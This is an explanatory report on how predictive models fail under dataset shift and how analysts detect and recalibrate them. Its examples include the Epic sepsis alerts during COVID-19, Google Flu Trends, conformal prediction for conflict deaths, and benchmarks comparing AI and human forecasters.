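The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical software company, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms. One of these researchers chaired the committee that made the decision.

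Nurses had noticed the problem from the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

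A statistical monitor might have helped, but not by much. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the share of patients flagged across the 24 hospitals stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It reached 10.6% in the second week of cases and 15% in the third. A CUSUM test on these pooled figures would have raised an alarm by the end of the third week, and Michigan acted in its fourth week of cases. Michigan's own figures would have been noisier than the pooled ones.

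Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts don't establish that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If hospitals had only lost patients who never set off an alert, the share flagged would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before, and some of these patients may have had sepsis. Switching off the alerts could still have been right, because even accurate alerts take up overstretched staff's time, and many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

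Whether analysts detect a shift can depend on the length of the time window they examine. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks, using data from seven Toronto hospitals. They tested the model's outputs for shifts because deaths become known too late. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used 14-day windows.

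### Has the model become worse?

An alarm means that the data have changed, but the change does not always make forecasts worse. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise objects photographed from one side, then tested it on pictures taken from the other. The classifier did just as well, although the two sets of pictures were clearly different. The researchers found a harmless shift even between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes had a slightly different shape.

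Analysts need data on outcomes to tell whether a model still fits the world. In the border example, cheaper transport, more wars and more bluffing each raised the number of massings by the same amount. The model's inputs and outputs are therefore the same in all three cases, and analysts cannot tell from them alone whether the 14% forecast is still right.

Harm can also occur without an alarm. In the bread example, if prices kept moving as usual after the subsidy ended, monitoring prices or forecasts would have revealed nothing unusual.

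Some newer methods try to estimate how much a shift has harmed a model's predictions without knowing the outcomes of the new cases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain part of a model to stay right on some old cases with known outcomes while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the model makes larger errors on the old cases. If the model can reverse its predictions without such errors, the old data probably did little to support those predictions, and the method raises an alarm.

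On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, and it was the best at balancing detection of harmful shifts against ignoring harmless ones. It is mathematically guaranteed to separate old data from new only when the shift is very large, and the guarantee's conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked them. The method also could not tell bluffing from cheaper transport, because its inputs would be identical in both cases.

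Leest and colleagues suggest reproducing the change on old data whose outcomes are known. In the earlier example, where fighting in a province cut the share of incidents reported from 60% to 15%, an analyst could delete three quarters of the old reports at random, run the model on the rest, and measure how much worse its forecasts become. The result also estimates how much repairing the reporting would improve the forecasts. In experiments with simulated faults, the method generally helped to separate such faults from real changes in the population. But because it relies on old outcomes, it cannot detect a new relation between inputs and outcomes, such as one caused by the end of a bread subsidy.

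Checking the model against some true answers is more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell old data from new, labelling the cases it rates most likely to be new, and testing the original model on them. In their experiments, this required labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images. Checking only the strangest cases may exaggerate the average harm, so an analyst who wants the overall error rate should also check a random sample. When outcomes keep arriving, she can use a risk monitor, as described in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). The monitor tests whether average error has risen too far above its normal level, so harmless changes in the inputs do not trigger it.

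Analysts have to wait to learn whether forecasts of war were right, and the number of outcomes they need depends on the error. If the 14% forecast is still right, there is less than a 1% chance that five or more of the next ten massings will end in an attack. If the true risk is 64%, that chance is almost 90%, so ten outcomes would usually reveal the error. If bluffing has cut the risk to 6%, detecting the change would take roughly a hundred outcomes. At a rate of 1,250 massings per 10,000 border-months, analysts watching 20 borders would need about four months to collect ten outcomes and more than three years to collect a hundred.

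## Can forecasts be recalibrated during a crisis?

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities or intervals without rebuilding the model. It can work during a crisis if analysts know what kind of shift has occurred, or if outcomes arrive quickly enough to show how wrong the forecasts are. Recalibrating from new inputs alone requires strong assumptions about what has changed, so analysts who can't justify those assumptions have to wait for outcomes.

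### Correcting for a new base rate

Prior correction assumes label shift, a change only in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a model learned from a record in which wars began in 0.5% of country-months, and the base rate has since risen to 5%. To correct a forecast, an analyst converts it to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

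A forecast of 10% has odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The base-rate odds have risen from 0.005/0.995 to 0.05/0.95, a factor of 10.5. The new odds are therefore 1.16, and the corrected forecast is 1.16/2.16, or about 54%. The same factor applies to every forecast, so 1% becomes 9.6% and 50% becomes 91%. The ranking of countries stays the same, and so the AUC does too.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the new base rate. If ten of 200 countries had an onset last month, the best estimate is 5%, but anything from about 2.4% to 9% is plausible. Over that range, the corrected forecast ranges from 35% to 69%. Even the low end is far from the original 10%, so a rough correction is much better than none, provided that the shift is a label shift.

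Analysts can also estimate the new base rate before they learn any outcomes. The method of Lipton and colleagues uses the share of cases that the model flags. In the border example, the model flags every massing of troops, and so 80% of the months before an attack and 5% of the others. If the flagged share has risen to 12.5%, the new base rate q must satisfy

0.125 = 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q)

which gives q = 10%. The model can be biased or badly calibrated, but it has to flag the two kinds of month at different rates, and the estimate is more precise when those rates are far apart. With one month of data on 200 borders, the margin of error here is about six percentage points either way. If the model flagged 30% of attack months and 20% of the others, the margin would be more than 50 points.

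In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues published a related method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its flags. It corrects every new forecast using the current estimate of the base rate, averages the corrected forecasts to get the next estimate, and repeats. In the border example, the estimate starts at 1%, rises to 1.9%, 3.3% and 5.1%, and eventually settles at 10%. This version does need a model that was well calibrated on the old data.

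With a base rate of 10%, prior correction raises the forecast probability of war from 14% to 64% when troops mass. That increase is correct if wars have become more common. If governments are bluffing instead, the true probability is 6%, and the correction increases the error from 8 percentage points to 58.

The method also fails when attackers change how they prepare. Suppose attacks have become ten times as common, but half of the attackers who would have massed troops now hide them, so visible massings come before only 40% of attacks. The model then flags 8.5% of border-months, and the formula gives a base rate of 4.7%, less than half the true figure. Lipton and colleagues also assume that the training data include every outcome that can now occur. If naval quarantines are new, the formula will count them as some mixture of attacks and quiet months.

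### Reweighting old cases

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. It is closer to retraining than to recalibration, but it needs no new outcomes. The modeller fits the model again after giving each old case a weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p(x) measures how common inputs like x were in the record and q(x) how common they are now. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 build-ups on record had fewer than 15,000 troops, but only half of today's do. Each small build-up gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each large one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Large build-ups now make up half of the total weight, so a simple model can no longer fit them badly in order to fit the small ones well.

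With many inputs, an analyst can't read these weights from a table but can estimate them with a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones, like those used to detect a shift. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old case an 80% chance of being new, that case's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Weighting makes the record less informative because a few cases count much more than the rest. In the example, the 1,000 weighted build-ups provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The problem becomes severe where the record has few similar cases. If 5% of today's build-ups involve more than 100,000 troops and only one on record did, that one gets a weight of 50, and the forecast for very large build-ups depends mostly on how it ended. If no build-up on record was that large, p(x) is zero and there is no old case to weight.

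### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling makes no assumption about the cause of a shift, but it needs outcomes from the new conditions. It divides a classifier's raw scores z by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z/T)

Setting T above 1 makes the model less confident. For a yes-or-no classifier, T = 2 turns a 90% probability into 75%. The analyst chooses the T that gives the smallest log loss on cases with known outcomes. Changing T doesn't change which answer the model ranks highest, so its accuracy stays the same.

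Suppose a classifier labels satellite images as "launcher" or "no launcher" with 90% confidence, but an analyst checks 50 new images and finds that only 35 of them are labeled correctly. Setting the temperature T to 2.6 lowers the stated confidence to 70%. With 50 images, the true accuracy could be about 13 points higher or lower, but checking them takes less than an afternoon. Recalibrating a forecast of crisis onsets on 50 onsets would take more than four years if one occurred each month worldwide.

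Temperature scaling also cannot always correct overconfidence in very bad models, because it cannot lower confidence in the preferred answer below 50% when there are two possible answers, or below 33% when there are three. The Air Force program that was right 25% of the time with 90% confidence would have stayed overconfident at any temperature, unless it had at least four possible answers.

Analysts often have no outcomes from the crisis, so they use a temperature fitted to older data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided early evidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that this does not work well. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and found that every method they tested became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration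 error rose sharply on more distorted ones. In a test on predicting ad clicks, they randomly replaced some of the input categories, and the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected one.

Ensembles did best overall, and five models gave most of the benefit. Unlike a fixed temperature, an ensemble lowers confidence mainly on unfamiliar inputs, where its members' predictions tend to differ.

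Later tests mostly agree that temperature scaling is unreliable on distorted data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that adjusting a model's probabilities after training improves calibration under mild distortion but can worsen it when the distortion is severe. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. At the third of five levels of cloud, the models trained on satellite and aerial pictures had an average gap of 0.400 between confidence and accuracy. Applying a temperature fitted to clear images left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.403.

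The alternatives Lehmann and colleagues tried were not much better. Ensembles helped somewhat at that level of cloud, but for one model they made calibration worse at the highest level. A more cautious type of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The researchers also set aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence for a person to check, but this stopped improving accuracy as the cloud thickened, because the models were as confident in many of their mistakes as in their correct predictions.

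In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or region, instead of artificial distortions. Single models were better calibrated after a shift when the recalibration data included some unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures.

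A likely explanation is that the textures made the recalibrated models less confident in general. This fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that calibration on familiar data often became worse. An analyst who uses the method accepts overly cautious forecasts in calm periods in exchange for less overconfidence in a crisis. The method did not help ensembles. The researchers got the best results from ensembles of models first trained on very large, general image collections, recalibrating each model separately on ordinary data before combining them.

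All of these tests used classifiers with thousands of labelled examples, mostly images. A conflict model has far fewer onsets to learn from, and its usual error is to give too low a probability. Raising the temperature increases low probabilities, but it moves every forecast towards 50% whether or not wars have become more common, so at T = 2 a forecast of 0.5% becomes 6.6%.

### Conformal prediction

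Conformal prediction produces intervals instead of probabilities, and can be added to any model. Suppose a model has made 99 forecasts of monthly deaths, all for months outside its training data, and the outcomes are now known. The analyst sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 40 deaths. If the next forecast is 60 deaths, the 90% interval runs from 20 to 100.

This works if the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, which gets wider intervals. But the 90% is an average over all forecasts and is not guaranteed for wars or any other particular group.

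A crisis breaks exchangeability because new errors tend to be larger than old ones. If errors follow a bell curve and become three times as large, 90% intervals based on the old errors contain the outcome only about 42% of the time.

Some versions allow for a shift, but require the analyst to know a great deal about it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes one that applies importance weights to the old errors. This works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the weights are known or estimated very accurately. Another version widens the intervals enough to cover any new distribution within a stated distance of the old one, but the analyst has no data for choosing that distance.

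### Learning from misses

The method that Gibbs and Candès propose, adaptive conformal inference, requires no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the intervals after each outcome. Let α be the target share of misses, such as 10%, and let α_t be the share that the method currently aims for. The rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts.

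With a 10% target and a step size of 0.02, each miss lowers α_t by 1.8 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.2 points. Five misses in a row lower it from 10% to 1%, so the nominal coverage (the intended coverage of the next interval) rises from 90% to 99%. Because each correction comes after a miss, the five failed intervals had nominal levels of 90%, 91.8%, 93.6%, 95.4% and 97.2%. With monthly forecasts, an analyst would have spent five months of a new war with intervals that were too narrow.

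A sixth miss would push α_t below zero, and the next interval would then include every possible value. Before that point, an interval can be no wider than the largest recorded error allows. If the record contains only calm months, a 99% interval may still be far too narrow, and one more miss would make the next interval too wide to be useful. Adding each new error to the record helps, because later intervals can then widen to match the errors already seen in the crisis. After the five misses, it would take 45 successes, or nearly four years of monthly forecasts, for the nominal coverage to return to 90%.

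A larger step size would speed up both changes, but the intervals would swing between too wide and too narrow in ordinary times. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which is even slower. At that step size, five misses in a row would raise the nominal coverage only to 92.25%.

They prove that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

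(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value of α_t. With a step size of 0.02, this is 46/T. To guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of the target, an analyst would need 920 forecasts, or 77 years of monthly forecasts for one country.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. For example, a method that covered every outcome in 90 quiet months and missed every outcome in 10 months of war would exactly meet a target miss rate of 10%.

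Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in stock prices. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, in the financial crisis of 2008. The adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to 90% throughout. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so the result shows that the method recovered within about two years but not how well it performed in the first weeks of the crisis. The method also had the advantage of a new outcome every trading day.

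Pooling countries would supply outcomes faster, but it could make the intervals less reliable for countries in crisis. Suppose one rule sets the intervals for 200 countries, and in one month it misses ten outcomes, all in countries where wars have just begun. The overall miss rate is 5%, below the target, so the rule narrows every interval.

### Separate intervals for peace and war

Randahl and colleagues address this last problem with bin-conditional conformal prediction. They divided death tolls into seven bins: 0, 1–2, 3–7, 8–20, 21–54, 55–148, and 149 or more. For each bin, the method uses only past months whose actual toll fell in that bin, and sets an error limit that 90% of them did not exceed. It then keeps every possible toll for the new month that would imply an error within the limit for its own bin.

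| Method | All outcomes covered | Months without deaths covered | Months with deaths covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Two bins (zero, above zero) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Seven bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two-bin version does as well as the seven-bin version in this table, but its coverage is uneven among the violent months, which using seven bins corrects. Randahl and colleagues describe the average increase in width over the standard method as slight, though it grows with the number of bins.

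An invented example shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose the model's errors were at most 800 deaths in 90% of the past months that had at least 149. If it now forecasts two deaths for a quiet country, the method keeps every toll from 149 to 802, as well as zero. It may leave out some tolls in between, which would split the interval into separate ranges. The high range is a useful reminder that war is possible, but the interval cannot help an analyst decide which of several quiet countries with similar forecasts to watch, because they all get the same one.

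The last bin also groups a month with 150 deaths with one that has 50,000. Coverage across that bin could be 90% even if the forecast intervals missed all of the largest wars. In a simulation, coverage fell below 90% for the highest values even with six bins.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. Randahl and colleagues randomly divided country-months from 2000 to 2022 into training, calibration and test sets, and repeated this 1,000 times. Months from the same war could therefore appear in all three sets. They acknowledge that conflict may change over time, and suggest that the good results indicate some robustness to such change. But a random division makes the calibration and test data exchangeable, so the results cannot show how well the method works when they are not. A better test would, for example, calibrate the method on the years before 2020 and apply it to the wars that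 followed.

Another way to treat peace and war differently is to build the distinction into the model. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, put each country in one of four states: peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. The state depends on whether the country had conflict deaths in the current month and the one before. When a peaceful country records a death, the model moves it to escalation and uses relations learned from other countries in that state. The switch takes one month instead of five misses. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the model was one of only two entries in the VIEWS challenge to beat all four benchmarks on all three scores. It still reacts to violence that has already started, and it assumes that new escalations resemble old ones.

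### Google Flu Trends

If recalibration is not enough, a modeller can retrain the model on data from the crisis. But the retrained model can fail again, as happened with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches.

Google introduced the system in 2008. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how it worked. Google counted 50 million common search queries in each American state over time and compared each one with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) figures for flu-like illness. It kept the 45 queries that matched best and combined them in a linear model. According to early reports, the estimates were 97% accurate compared with the CDC's data. The system was appealing because search data are available almost at once, while official figures take longer to collect.

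The system estimated how many people had flu-like symptoms. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that this number does not necessarily follow the number of actual flu infections. The way the system selected search queries was another weakness. A query can match the flu figures because sick people type it, or because it is popular every winter. The record covered only a few flu seasons, all peaking in the colder months, so it could not fully separate these two explanations. With 50 million candidate queries, some that were unrelated to flu were bound to match well.

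In spring 2009, a new strain of the H1N1 flu virus began to spread at a time of year when flu normally declines. Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe the pandemic as the first opportunity to evaluate the system in an outbreak outside the normal season. In September 2009, Google produced an updated model that used data from the start of the pandemic.

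Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, compared both versions with official data up to December 2009. Data from some of those months had been used to build the new version, so a close match in those months would be weak evidence that it could handle the next change.

The next change came within a few years. Between 2011 and 2013, the system overestimated flu incidence and the number of doctor visits, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Social media* reports two explanations. Heavy news coverage led more people to search for flu, and the system could not distinguish these searches from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. The first is a concept shift, because the same number of searches corresponded to fewer sick people.

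Retraining may have contributed. Suppose people normally make ten relevant searches for each case of flu, but made only five in the first wave of the pandemic. A model fitted to normal years would estimate half the actual number of cases. If Google retrained it on five searches per case, and people went back to making ten, it would estimate twice the actual number. The real update was more complicated, and the published explanations do not establish how much of the later error came from it. But the same thing happened to the spam filter that was repeatedly retrained on which words were innocent. Each retraining corrects the last error, but helps with the next one only if conditions stay as they were in the most recent data.

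Google had a simpler option, because the CDC kept publishing official figures. If its flu estimates had been twice the official number for several weeks, halving the next one would have removed most of the error, whatever its cause. Adaptive conformal inference uses the same idea. It suits flu because reliable outcomes arrive every week, whereas a forecaster of new wars can make this kind of correction only after several wars have begun.

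## Do large language models handle unprecedented events better?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text and then produces text, which can include probabilities and the reasoning behind them. By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built on these models did about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about current affairs. It is much less clear whether these systems can foresee surprises, because the tests contain so few surprising events.

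### What reading adds

A conflict model uses only the variables its designers chose. In the bread example, the model kept forecasting a 2% chance of riots after the subsidy ended. Without retraining, a language model can take into account a report in this morning's news that the treasury has run out of money. Its training text may also cover precedents that a conflict dataset leaves out. For example, that text includes accounts of the American quarantine of Cuba in 1962, which the model can compare with a new naval quarantine.

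Language models are also fast. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. Such a system can look up base rates for almost every part of a forecast, where a person would often rely on a hunch.

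A model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so the model may treat a fallen government as still in power unless a search corrects it. Stored knowledge alone seems to help little with questions about current events. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, and found that the benchmark's standard models scored barely better than a constant 50% forecast on prediction-market questions unless they saw the market's price.

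The evidence is mixed on whether searching for news helps language models, though it should. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares bots that used the same language model with different search tools. A bot with a good news service scored higher than one that did no research, but the margins of error overlapped.

The written record could also distort a model's analogies, because people write far more about crises that end in war. In the border record, 80 of 575 build-ups ended in an attack. If each of those 80 had produced 1,000 articles and each of the others only 10, then 94% of the articles about build-ups would describe one that led to an attack. A model that estimated the risk of attack from how often it had read about each outcome would greatly overestimate it.

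Instructions can instead push a model toward predicting the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is usually sound advice, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as "no". It is less useful to an analyst trying to predict when the status quo will end.

### ForecastBench

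The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence that either was better but does not show that they were equal.

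ForecastBench reports accuracy on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared error adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100. The table shows scores on market questions from Dominus' analysis in August.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Constant 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's standard models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
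| Anyone who simply copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The human comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The superforecasters' score comes from 39 people who forecast only once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and the AI systems answered different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the dispute, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its own statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

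Most systems also failed to improve on the published consensus. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price when Dominus tested them individually. Testing them this way is reasonable because other people had already singled them out.

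A system that stays close to the market price will miss whatever the market misses. Some developers have profited by betting against prices. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, reprinted from *The Economist*, reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million. FutureSearch's gain could easily be luck, and the Preseen developer's return is the sixth-best in the history of the prediction market Kalshi, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system could do.

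### Metaculus tournaments

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The Cup asks about topical events, such as whether an American state would restrict the building of data centres. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, because the tournament is not a strict head-to-head test.

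Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval series. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and 173 bots answered the same 99 questions. The organisers chose the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combined their forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

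The score for a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 40% and the Pros 50%, the bots score −22. Their average was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, which is also too small a difference to be significant. As individuals, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that summer.

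A single surprise can matter a great deal under this rule. If an unlikely event happens after the Pros gave it 5% and the bots gave it 1%, the bots fall 161 points behind on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 1.6 points per question, which is more than their deficit in the spring. A near tie is therefore weak evidence about which side would notice an approaching war.

Neither competition is mainly about conflict. FutureEval includes geopolitics and nuclear risks, but also sports and cryptocurrencies. ForecastBench's headline results combine conflict questions with questions about share prices and Wikipedia pages. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to political analysis. The group, which monitors democracy, published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside expert forecasts. But the expert forecasts cover only six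 events, too few to rank the forecasters reliably.

### Do the gains hold on surprises?

The ForecastBench announcement does not separate rare outcomes from common ones, and as with conflict forecasts, a forecaster can have a good average score and still miss the surprises. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters' 57 questions included a somewhat smaller share of these near-certain questions. Even if 28 of the 57 had each had a 5% chance of an upset, we would expect only one or two upsets. The comparison between humans and AI on market questions is therefore almost no evidence of which handles upsets better.

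In Dominus' analysis, when the market's squared error on a question rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. The market's error was largest when the market was confident and wrong, so forecasters seem to have done relatively well on surprises.

But a forecaster can achieve this without any foresight by being less certain about everything. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance and she gives it 15%. If the event happens, her squared error is 0.72 and the market's is 0.90. If it doesn't, hers is 0.0225 and the market's is 0.0025. If such events happen 5% of the time, her average error is 0.0575, worse than the market's 0.0475. Judging her only on the surprises would still make her look better than the market, which is the same forecaster's dilemma as in the dispute over weather records.

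Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures.

One explanation for the forecasters' misses on AI progress is bad luck. Events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen, and because advances in AI tend to cluster, years of misses may amount to one large error rather than many independent ones. The other explanation is that the forecasters' usual method of slightly adjusting a historical base rate fails here, because it works badly if the rate of progress keeps changing. If the second explanation is right, language models have inherited a weakness of human forecasters that would also matter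 in a crisis.

Asking a model to set aside its usual assumptions may not help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when they ask an AI to adopt the view that progress will be fast, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

Crisis analysis also depends on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of each step towards a naval blockade given the steps before it. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

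### Why tests on past events mislead

Surprises are rare, so a researcher might prefer to test a language model on past ones, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. If the data include articles from March 2022, the model's "forecast" of Russia's invasion of Ukraine may partly reproduce what those articles reported.

Memorizing even a few outcomes can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a test has 100 questions about unlikely events, five of which happened. A forecaster who answers 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475. A model that has memorized two of the five, and answers 95% for those and 5% for everything else, scores about 0.03. It appears to have predicted two of the five events, but it would have no such advantage in a real crisis.

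The problem is probably worst for the events analysts care about most. A border build-up that doesn't lead to war may leave a few news reports, while an invasion leads to thousands of later articles, many of which explain the warning signs. A model is therefore especially likely to score well from memory on a test made up of famous surprises.

Answers can also leak through search. An article first published before an invasion may have been updated afterwards without a change to its date. A search engine may also give a higher rank to pages that became important only because the invasion happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, expresses scepticism about claims that language models have beaten superforecasters on past questions, and notes that many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaked information.

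Developers can limit a system's searches to a stored snapshot of old pages, then change its instructions and run the same questions again. A human forecaster could not repeat the questions without remembering the first attempt. But the snapshot does not remove what the model learned in training, and developers who keep the version that scores best may be fitting it to those particular questions.

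FutureSearch used stored pages to test several models on events from spring 2026. It checked a sample of search queries from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found no terms that had become relevant only later. But this model was trained more recently than some of the others, so it knew more about the news of that period and could search more effectively. Most of the wins that FutureSearch examined were correct "no" answers about whether something would happen by a deadline, which is a useful skill but a different one from foreseeing an event that breaks the pattern.

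The cleanest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do. The drawback is that results arrive slowly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that most of the questions resolved so far were those with the shortest horizons.

### Teaching a model not to answer

A language model would be safer in a crisis if it declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to do this for models that choose from a list of options, such as those that sort reports into border clashes, airspace violations and seizures of fishing boats.

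The method first estimates how likely the model is to be wrong on each case. It uses signs of uncertainty, such as a small gap between the two most likely options, and the smaller model also checks whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order. The model answers only if this risk score r(x) is below a threshold τ. The aim is to keep the error rate among answered cases,

R(τ) = P(wrong answer | r(x) ≤ τ),

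below a target such as 10%.

The researchers choose τ using cases with known answers that they did not use to build the risk score. They start with a strict threshold and gradually loosen it. At each step, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate that should hold with 90% confidence, and they stop when the bound reaches the target. For example, if the model answers 100 of these cases, it can get at most five wrong under a 10% target and at most one under a 5% target.

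The threshold's guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the ones used to set it, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for a shift the method has not seen, so they measured how often it failed.

The experiments used two small language models, with about 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic and answering science questions. The test sets introduced unfamiliar topics, changed how often each answer was correct, or altered the options. Nine shifted test sets and three training runs gave 27 tests for each model.

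| Method, with a 10% target | Smaller model: cases answered | Smaller model: tests over target | Larger model: cases answered | Larger model: tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 43% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 5 of 27 |
| Simpler learned risk score | 38% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 9 of 27 |

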